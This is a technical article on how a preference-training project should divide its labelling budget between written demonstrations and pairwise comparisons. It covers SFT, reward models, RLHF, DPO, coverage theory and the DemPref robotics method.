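# When to switch from collecting demonstrations to collecting comparisons in preference-based training

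## The two kinds of data and the decision between them

Preference-based training shapes a language model with comparisons, also called preferences, which are labellers' judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. It usually follows a stage in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are responses that labellers write to show what the model should do. Both kinds of data take time and money to collect, so a project has to decide how many demonstrations to collect before switching to comparisons. There is no accepted answer, and Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) still describe the division of a fixed labelling budget as an open problem in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*.

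### One prompt, labelled both ways

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in a sentence or two. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on a date the next day, when he and the woman plan to cycle to the beach. In his own summary, he mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, the beach and his terror, and asks what to bring and do. This summary is a demonstration that a model can learn to imitate, but it is imperfect because a reader who saw only the summary might think he was taking a partner of three years to the beach.

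For a comparison, a labeller reads the same post and two summaries written by models, then picks one. In this case, one model wrote that the poster is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and is asking what they should bring and do. The other wrote that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling to the beach, and that he is nervous and would like tips. The dataset then holds the post, both summaries and the choice, and no person has to write a summary.

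Comparisons are appealing largely because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert says in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a written summary may carry thousands.

### From labels to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the usual sequence its best-known form when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations. Older papers and robotics call this behavioural cloning. The training minimises the loss

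$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the demonstration a labeller wrote for it, and $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of all such pairs. The policy $\pi$ is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with exactly $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The loss shrinks as the policy gives the demonstrations more probability, but it has no term for quality. An invented fact and a harmless synonym count the same if the policy gives them the same probability, and Stiennon and colleagues give this as one reason for going beyond SFT.

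Next, the SFT model answers a set of prompts several times each, and labellers judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent. A count of pairs therefore overstates the number of separate judgements.

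To turn choices into something that training can raise, most methods borrow a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score. If two responses have the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, a labeller prefers the first with probability

$$P(\text{first beats second})=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the difference matters. If every response to a prompt scored ten points lower, labellers would make the same choices.

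A reward model estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters.

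Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the policy on its own outputs to raise this learned reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The parameters of the policy are $\theta$, and $x$ is now a prompt used to train the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps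 the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Far from those outputs, the policy can find responses that score highly but that people dislike, which is called overoptimization.

There is an exact expression for the best possible policy under this objective:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

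where $r$ is whatever reward the training uses and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The reference policy multiplies everything, so the demonstrations leave a lasting mark. If the SFT model produces a good response a thousand times less often than a bad one, the good response needs a reward lead of about $6.9\beta$ before the trained policy produces the two equally often.

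Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the reward model altogether. They solved it for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry probability. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of this stage, on a logarithmic scale. The average is over the comparisons in $D$, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Training widens the gap in $g$ in favour of the preferred response and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. DPO is popular for experiments that compare many budgets because it trains on stored pairs, without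 new samples.

### How the question arose

Work on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings goes back at least to 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their method was meant for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per judgement. The method used no demonstrations, so the question of when to switch did not arise. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined the two kinds of data in video games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied comparisons to text, and the resulting summarisers were "smart copiers" of their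 source. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the models' summaries to the human ones. But the human summaries came straight from Reddit and many were poor, so the result was not a fair test of comparisons against demonstrations. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), therefore called it "a significant open question" whether RL on comparisons beats imitation of an equal number of good demonstrations. They had the same trained labellers produce both kinds of data, and comparisons did clearly better only after many thousands of demonstrations.

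### The switching rule

The team chooses the number of demonstrations, $n$, and comparisons, $m$, to maximise $Q(n,m)$, the quality of the final model after training on them. Quality could be measured by how often labellers prefer the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. If a demonstration costs $c_D$, a comparison costs $c_C$, and the budget is $B$, the choice must satisfy $c_D n + c_C m \le B$.

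The marginal value of a label is the improvement that one more of its kind buys. The textbook rule is to divide each marginal value by its cost and to move to comparisons once

$$\frac{Q(n,m+1)-Q(n,m)}{c_C}\;>\;\frac{Q(n+1,m)-Q(n,m)}{c_D}$$

Labelling time alone can greatly change when to switch. Wu and colleagues timed labellers on passages from books and estimated that they took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Each labeller made three comparisons per passage, which divided the reading time among them. A comparison therefore took an estimated 2.3 minutes, or 1.8 when measured, against 6.5 for a demonstration. At those rates, a demonstration has to improve the model roughly three times as much as a comparison to be the better use of labeller time.

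Other projects face different prices. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison for labels from GPT-4o. For human labels, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, so the two cost about the same. Two teams with the same learning curves could therefore be right to switch at different points if their prices differ.

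### Where the rule misleads

The rule works if each extra label of a kind is worth a little less than the one before. The first comparisons do not follow this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance, and larger reward models did not get past this point with many fewer comparisons than small ones. $Q$ is nearly flat in $m$ over that range, so the first comparison adds almost nothing, and a team that applied the rule one label at a time might never switch, even if later comparisons would have been very valuable.

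At the pace of the book labellers, 2,000 comparisons take about 77 hours, in which the same people could write some 700 demonstrations. A sensible test compares how much the model would improve if the full 77 hours went to one kind of data or the other. The threshold will vary. The 2022 experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, and Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on as few as 700 human comparisons.

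Past the threshold, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain over the reference policy grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log m,\ K\}}$$

where $K$ is the amount of drift, in Kullback–Leibler terms, that the developer allows. Taken literally, and with $K$ large enough, a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons increases the gain by about 15 per cent, and a further rise to 100,000 by about 12. If $K$ is the smaller term, more comparisons bring nothing until the developer lets the policy drift further. The proof covers a stylised case in which responses have independent, normally distributed scores. The law also fitted experiments closely, though the labels in those came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and not from people. It measures gains from a given reference policy, so it leaves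 open what the same money would have done for that policy if it had gone to demonstrations.

The value of a comparison depends on $n$, the number of demonstrations, because the SFT model generates the responses that labellers compare. It also usually provides the reward model's initial weights, and the final stage of training starts from it and uses it as the reference. A few more demonstrations can therefore change the value of every later comparison. The marginal value of a demonstration measured at $m=0$, with no comparisons, leaves out this effect. In the extreme case, known as a cold start, preference fine-tuning on a model with no demonstrations achieves little, as Raghavendra and colleagues found in school mathematics.

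Demonstrations can also make later comparisons less valuable, because they may teach some of what the comparisons would have taught. The sign of $\partial^2 Q/\partial n\,\partial m$ shows whether they raise or lower that value, and the definitions don't determine it. Comparisons between weak responses can still be useful. Lambert points out that a model can learn from well-labelled pairs even when every response in them is wrong.

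A sounder rule compares whole plans. Suppose a team has $n$ demonstrations, no comparisons and an amount $b$ left to spend, and means to switch only once. It should switch now if

$$Q\!\left(n,\ \frac{b}{c_C}\right)\;\ge\;Q\!\left(n+k,\ \frac{b-k\,c_D}{c_C}\right)\qquad\text{for every } k>0 \text{ with } k\,c_D\le b$$

In words, there must be no $k$ for which buying $k$ more demonstrations leads to a better final model than spending the same money on comparisons. This version accounts for both the flat start and the interaction. It is hard to use in practice because the team has to know $Q$ for amounts of data far from what it currently has, and finding each value takes at least one full training run.

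Labels also arrive in bulk. Lambert describes a typical comparison contract that runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and much of the early data may be thrown away. Lambert also describes vendors that book their workers weeks or months ahead. With these schedules, a team may be unable to switch at the ideal moment even if it notices it.

### Order, share and signal

Discussions often conflate three separate questions: which kind of label to collect first, how to divide the budget between the two kinds, and what should trigger the switch.

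*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) used simulations to test whether a robot learner should receive a demonstration before or after preference questions. The learner received one demonstration and 15 questions in both cases, and starting with the demonstration worked better. Because the amounts never changed, this result doesn't show how many demonstrations to collect.

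Budget studies instead fix the order and vary the amounts. Wang and colleagues write performance as $P(N,r,B)$, where $N$ is the size of the model and $r$ is the share of the budget $B$ that goes to demonstrations. For a model of a given size, this is the same function as before, with $n=rB/c_D$ and $m=(1-r)B/c_C$. If the best share lies strictly between zero and one and the curve is smooth, the derivative with respect to $r$ is zero there, so demonstrations and comparisons have equal marginal value per unit of cost. Because performance can be almost flat around the best share, Wang and colleagues look for a near-optimal region, meaning all shares that reach at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the best performance, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance such as 5 per cent.

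A team must know its final budget to work out from a percentage when to stop collecting demonstrations. If all labels are equally priced, a 25 per cent share means 2,500 demonstrations in a budget of 10,000 labels and 5,000 in a budget of 20,000.

Such a team needs a signal it can observe as it works. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons become more efficient once the policy "has passed a quality threshold". This suggests tracking the policy's quality, but it doesn't give a threshold that another team could apply to another task. Loss on held-out examples can be a misleading measure of that quality. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations, this loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, while human ratings kept improving with further passes.

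### Collecting and training

The switch in data collection is also distinct from the switch in training, because labels can be stored and used at any point in training. Even when the number of demonstrations is fixed, a developer can still choose the step at which to stop SFT and begin RL. Wang and colleagues treat that choice as a separate problem from their own.

Demonstrations and comparisons don't have to be collected in the order that training uses them. In the book-summary project, Wu and colleagues could choose which type of label to collect in each round, and they trained on all past data every time. They started each new run of RL from the latest SFT model rather than the best RL model, because the RL models had lost variety in their writing. A demonstration collected late in the project could therefore still be used in the first stage of training. Comparisons can also serve as demonstrations.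 When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues create a reference policy by training on the preferred response from each pair.

The timing of demonstrations is more flexible than that of comparisons because a demonstration does not depend on any particular model. Lambert says comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, since different models write in different ways. Comparisons collected early, on the outputs of a weak policy, may therefore lose value as the policy improves, unlike early demonstrations. This favours collecting demonstrations first, although Lambert concedes that the need for fresh comparisons "is not well documented".

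## What theory says each kind of label can teach

Nobody has derived the quality function $Q(n,m)$ from first principles, so we can't calculate from theory how many demonstrations to collect before stopping. Theory does explain what each kind of label adds, and when collecting more of that kind adds little.

### Information per label

A demonstration carries more information the less the model expected it. If the policy gives a response the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the response carries $-\log_2\pi(y\mid x)$ bits, which is the SFT loss for that example in different units. At two bits per token (a word or part of a word), a 500-token answer carries 1,000 bits. The information in a comparison depends on how predictable the choice is. If the labeller picks the first response with probability $q$, and the model already knows this probability, the choice carries on average

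$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. That is one bit when $q=0.5$ and 0.47 when $q=0.9$.

By this measure, comparisons look much worse than demonstrations. A demonstration in the book-summary project took only about three times as long as a comparison, so a team that wanted the most bits per hour of labeling would never switch. But reinforcement learning (RL) works even though it also supplies few bits. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning with small adapters by the AI company Thinking Machines, RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, at one bit per attempt. An adapter with 3 million parameters, added to a model with 8 billion, had ample room for that information and reached the same accuracy as training the whole model.

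Much of the information in a demonstration describes wording that has no effect on quality, such as the choice between "terrified" and "very nervous". Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that SFT cannot distinguish the useful features of a demonstration from the incidental ones, so the model has to store both. A reward correlates only with the features that matter, and the effects of the others cancel out over many samples.

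One experiment compared RL and SFT when only a handful of a model's parameters could change. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 76 per cent on school mathematics problems. With 13 trainable parameters, RL raised its score to 91 per cent and SFT raised it to 83. With 120, the scores were 95 and 84, and SFT worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. The experiment measures how much a model must store, not how many labels a team must buy. RL had an automatic check on some 90,000 attempts at 7,500 problems, and that many human comparisons would be expensive.

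Comparisons can also carry extra information that does not help the learner. When a labeller sorts pictures into ten classes, the correct class carries at most 3.3 bits, while comparing every pair of classes gives a full ranking, worth up to 21.8 bits. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) proves that, for some linear classification problems, the full ranking does not reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Comparisons helped when the learner could choose which ones to request.

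In some tasks, the goal is to get the wording right. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) reports that when the aim was to write like one particular person, 500 comparisons by that person were less effective than four demonstrations.

It is more useful to measure how much a label reduces uncertainty about what people want. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured this with simulated people in small grid worlds, where the learner had to infer the reward for stepping on each colour of tile. Demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person nearly always acted well, and comparisons were more informative when the person made many mistakes. The calculation left out the cost of each label, so the more informative label is not necessarily better value for money.

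### The limit of imitation

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the SFT loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of the demonstrations. If a fifth of the demonstrations contain an invented fact, about a fifth of the model's answers will too. Taking the model's most likely answer instead of sampling can filter out mistakes that differ from writer to writer, but it keeps mistakes that most writers share.

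Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, show the limitation by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. The implied reward for an output $y$, when the demonstration is $y_i$, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y_i\}}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is 1 if the output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, so an equally good paraphrase or even a better answer gets 0. But a labeller comparing two outputs can give credit for these answers.

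An older argument from robotics is that an imitator's errors compound. The imitator trains only on situations the demonstrator reached, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, gives the standard bounds. If the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations, its expected mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. If the demonstrator also labels the situations the imitator reaches, they grow only as $T\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, these terms are 10 and 0.1. Sun concludes that this is why RL from human feedback beats SFT, and the Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* describes a similar drift in the text that SFT models generate.

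The argument applies only partly to language models. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot can learn to recover from a mistake, while a language model can only add to what it has written, unless it has some way to backtrack. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length before they answer, since Thinking Machines saw backtracking develop during RL. But the better bound also assumes an expert who supplies the right action in each situation, and a comparison only shows which of two whole outputs the labeler preferred.

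The clearest way to surpass the demonstrators is to sample several answers from a model that imitates them and keep the best. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a source of data that is right 10 per cent of the time, which a perfect imitator would match. If a reliable judge picks the best of ten independent samples, the chance of a correct answer is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, and with 30 samples it is 96 per cent. RL can train the policy towards such answers. The method fails if the demonstrators are never right or the judge cannot recognise a right answer.

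A learned reward is an imperfect judge, and the guarantee has to allow for its errors. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a bound of the form

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RL}})\ \le\ a\,C\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$$

Here $J$ is the true average reward minus the penalty for drift, $\pi^*$ is the best policy under that objective and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy that RL produces. $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, and $a$ is a constant. $C$ is large when the reference policy rarely produces responses that nearby policies favour. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so its $J$ is its average reward. If SFT has reproduced the demonstrators faithfully, RL is guaranteed to surpass their average reward whenever $J(\pi^*)$ exceeds that average by more than $aC\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$. If the reward model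 is poor or $C$ is large, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

Surpassing every response in the data is harder, because the model has to extrapolate. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible responses whose quality depends on two features. The first response has only feature one, the third has only feature two, and the second has half of each. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and labellers compare only the second and third. If they prefer the second, the model can learn that feature one is good, which makes the first response better still. If each response then leads the next by 1 on the log scale, the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The preferred second response falls from 33 to 24 per cent, while the first, which nobody judged, rises to 67.

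That inference is correct only if quality follows the shared features. Song and colleagues show that DPO can raise the probability of bad responses when the model treats each response as unrelated to the others. Overoptimization is a similar failure.

### Judging and producing

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to show why judging can be easier than producing. To judge routes, a model only has to learn that those reaching the exit without crossing a wall beat all others. Learning to produce a route takes many more examples because the model must learn the right direction at every junction.

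They use this difference to explain a puzzle about training on comparisons. RL on a learned reward uses no human information beyond the original labels. They prove that RL on the learned reward ends at the same policy as training directly on the pairs if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They also pair each demonstration with the model's own answer and mark the demonstration as better. A simple linear version of this procedure gives, on average, the same update as SFT, so turning demonstrations into artificial comparisons adds nothing in that case.

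In practice the two methods did not perform equally well. The team trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, starting from one SFT model and one set of human comparisons. The offline version ran DPO on the stored pairs. For the online version, they fitted a reward model, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the top and bottom ones. Judged by GPT-4o, the online version did better by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, which counts against the idea that online training does better only because it uses more samples.

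Their preferred explanation assumes that the true reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it, and that a reward model needs fewer examples to learn a simpler function. If both hold, the reward model learns a simple function and RL has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple functions, whereas direct training on the pairs searches among all policies. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

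The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing, and two experiments supported this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them was nearly as easy as judging them, and online training gained at most about one percentage point. In the other, online training brought no gain when the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human summary appear in the same order in the model's. Computing this score requires the human summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it out.

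These experiments compare two ways of using comparisons. Swamy and colleagues do not test RL against SFT on an equal budget, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations and cite studies in which learning a reward from demonstrations beat plain SFT. If they are right, comparisons should be most useful for long outputs that people can judge by a simple standard. When a labeller has to research a question before judging two answers, a comparison may cost almost as much as a demonstration, which weakens the case for switching early.

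### Coverage

All of this assumes that the policy sometimes produces something worth preferring. Coverage is the amount of probability that the policy generating the outputs gives to good responses. Chen and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing the model $\pi$ with a target policy $\pi_T$ that performs the task well:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

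A model's coverage value is the share of the target's responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the target's probability, so lower is better despite the name. Picking the best of roughly $N$ samples provably falls short of the target by an amount of the same order as this share. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for this selection to succeed. The theory is less complete for RL, but some form of coverage is expected to be necessary there too.

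SFT improves coverage, provided the demonstrations include good responses. Chen and colleagues prove this for next-token training in general, which includes SFT with some caveats, and find that coverage can improve much faster than the loss, especially on long sequences. The two can also move in opposite directions. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's divergence from the training data kept falling. This is another reason not to stop collecting demonstrations just because the held-out loss has levelled off. Coverage is usually impossible to compute because it depends on the target's unknown probabilities, but a team can sample outputs and count how many are good.

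For preference fine-tuning, Song and colleagues distinguish two conditions on the reference policy. Global coverage requires

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response. Local coverage requires the same kind of limit only for policies within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while RL on a learned reward needs only the local kind.

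The proof uses a reference policy that can produce responses A and B but never C. Every comparison is between A and B, so the DPO loss contains no term for C. A policy can therefore fit the comparisons almost perfectly and still move some probability to C, however bad C is. RL samples from the policy during training, so the drift penalty applies as soon as the policy produces C.

Neither condition translates into a number of demonstrations. Global coverage requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would exceed $10^{234}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Even the local constant can grow exponentially with the allowed drift. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a bound, also valid for DPO, that depends on coverage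 of individual states and actions instead of whole sequences. This helps with a robot that can reach the same positions by many routes. But a language model's state is all the text so far, so the final state and token determine the entire response, and the two kinds of coverage are the same.

Experiments suggest that coverage accounts for part of the difference between methods. Song and colleagues added a drift penalty on fresh samples to DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate on Reddit summaries, as judged by GPT-4, from 44 to 51 per cent and reduced drift by 29 per cent. Swamy and colleagues reply that such a penalty does not close the whole gap with online training. The results for Llama-3-8B collected in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) are also mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the SFT model scored 15.2 per cent, DPO 25.1 and RL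 28.4, but SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference policy, scored 31.5.

The argument for starting with demonstrations is that they can raise the probability of responses the policy would never have sampled, and the SFT loss is largest for those responses. Comparisons rank only responses the policy has produced, so they can teach it about others only by extrapolation. RL also needs some successful samples to reinforce, so *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that earlier training on similar data must bring the model to a reasonable success rate before RL begins. In robotics, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) shows formally that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

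Limited coverage is also a reason to collect comparisons in rounds. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a comparison dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models.

### An illustration: how often a pair contains a contrast

The following numbers are illustrative, not experimental. Suppose every output is either good or bad, a share $p$ of the policy's outputs is good, and labellers see two independent outputs per prompt. A pair then contains one good and one bad output with probability $2p(1-p)$.

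| Share of good outputs, $p$ | Pairs with one good and one bad | Pairs needed for 100 such contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | about 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 18% | about 560 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 200 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | about 1,050 |

Demonstrations are very valuable when $p$ is at the bottom of the range. If a comparison takes 1.8 minutes, as in the book-summary project, labellers need about 1,500 hours to collect 100 contrasts at $p=0.001$ and about 17 hours at $p=0.1$. They could write more than 13,000 demonstrations in the time saved. If a few hundred are enough to raise $p$ to 0.1, a team should clearly write them first.

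This predicts a gradual lower threshold. While $p$ is small, doubling it almost doubles the share of useful pairs, but doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 raises that share only from 37.5 to 50 per cent. By then, better coverage is a weak reason to keep collecting demonstrations, though they may still be worth collecting for what they teach directly.

When $p$ rises above 0.5, contrasts become rarer again, so the policy tends to learn less from each comparison. This doesn't justify returning to demonstrations, because if the policy is good 95 per cent of the time and the demonstrators only 90, further imitation would make the policy worse. A team can instead move to harder prompts, where $p$ is closer to one half. Jiang and colleagues describe RL methods that select prompts of intermediate difficulty for this reason.

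Showing labellers more outputs per prompt also lowers the threshold. With $K$ outputs, the chance that at least one is good and at least one is bad is $1-p^K-(1-p)^K$. When $p=0.1$, this is 61 per cent for nine outputs, compared with 18 per cent for a pair, though ranking nine outputs takes longer. When $p=0.001$, it is still below 1 per cent for nine outputs. Since pairs of bad outputs can also be useful, the threshold may be lower than the formula implies.

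The average of $p$ over all prompts can be misleading. If half the prompts have $p=0.99$ and the other half have $p=0.01$, only about 2 per cent of pairs contain a contrast, even though the average is 0.5, which seems ideal for comparisons. The model has little left to learn from the easy prompts, and it still needs demonstrations for the hard ones.

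## Robot and game-playing studies of the order of demonstrations and preferences

Robotics researchers have treated the choice between a demonstration and a comparison as something the robot can calculate. This is feasible because the robot often has to learn only how much a few features matter to the person. Someone who wants an arm to reach across a table, for example, may care only about how close it gets to the goal, how low it stays and how far it keeps from an obstacle. A computer can work out what each demonstration or comparison reveals about the importance of these features.

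### How DemPref works

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced a method called DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). Bıyık, Losey and colleagues revised it in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The user first performs the task, usually steering the robot by remote control. The robot then shows pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the user picks the better one in each pair.

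DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(\xi)=\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ lists the trajectory's features, such as the gripper's average height, and $\omega$ lists the weights the user gives them. The weights are unknown, so the robot keeps a probability distribution over all possible values of $\omega$, called its belief, which starts out uniform.

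Demonstrations change this belief through the Boltzmann model of human behaviour. Under this model, a user performs a trajectory with probability

$$P(\xi\mid\omega)=\frac{e^{\beta_D\,\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{\beta_D\,\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi')}}$$

The user is more likely to demonstrate better trajectories but can make mistakes. The coefficient $\beta_D$ measures how reliable the user is, with zero meaning random behaviour. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each set of weights $\omega$ by the probability that a user with those weights would give these demonstrations.

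Both versions of DemPref simplify this step by dropping the denominator, which gives

$$b^0(\omega)\ \propto\ P(\omega)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\,\omega\cdot\sum_i\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

where $P(\omega)$ is the initial belief, $b^0$ is the belief after the demonstrations and $\xi_i$ is the $i$th demonstration. The denominator generally depends on $\omega$, so the simplification can distort the belief. Adding the same constant to one feature of every trajectory would not change which trajectory is best, but it would change $b^0$. Each extra demonstration also pushes the belief further towards weights that point in the direction of the summed features, even if those weights would make some other behaviour best.

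Next, the robot chooses the question $Q$ that maximises information minus cost, $I(\omega;q\mid Q)-c(Q)$, where $q$ is the user's answer. The information is

$$I(\omega;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q\mid \omega,Q)\big]$$

and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the user would find it hard to choose. The best questions are therefore ones that the user can answer easily but the robot cannot answer for itself. After each answer the robot updates its belief, using the Bradley–Terry model of choice, and picks another question. It chooses greedily, which means that it looks for the best next question and does not plan the ones after it.

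The 2019 version chose questions by a different criterion, volume removal, which scores a question only by how unpredictable its answer is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score on that criterion, although the robot learns nothing from the answer.

### Demonstrations first

Theorem 2 of the revised paper states that collecting demonstrations before questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions chosen without them. With the questions themselves left out of the notation, the proof runs:

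$$\begin{aligned}I(\omega;D,q^*)&=I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;q^*\mid D)\\&\ge I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;\tilde q\mid D)\\&=I(\omega;D,\tilde q)\end{aligned}$$

The two equalities use the chain rule, by which two pieces of data together carry the information in the first plus what the second adds. The inequality means that questions chosen with knowledge of the demonstrations are at least as informative as questions chosen without it.

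For a single question, the inequality follows directly, because a robot that has seen the demonstrations picks the most informative question available, and the question it would have asked without them is still available. The same argument covers several questions if the robot plans the whole sequence optimally. DemPref instead chooses questions one at a time, and the proof does not show that choosing the best next question leads to the best sequence. The paper acknowledges that greedy selection by information gain does not guarantee this.

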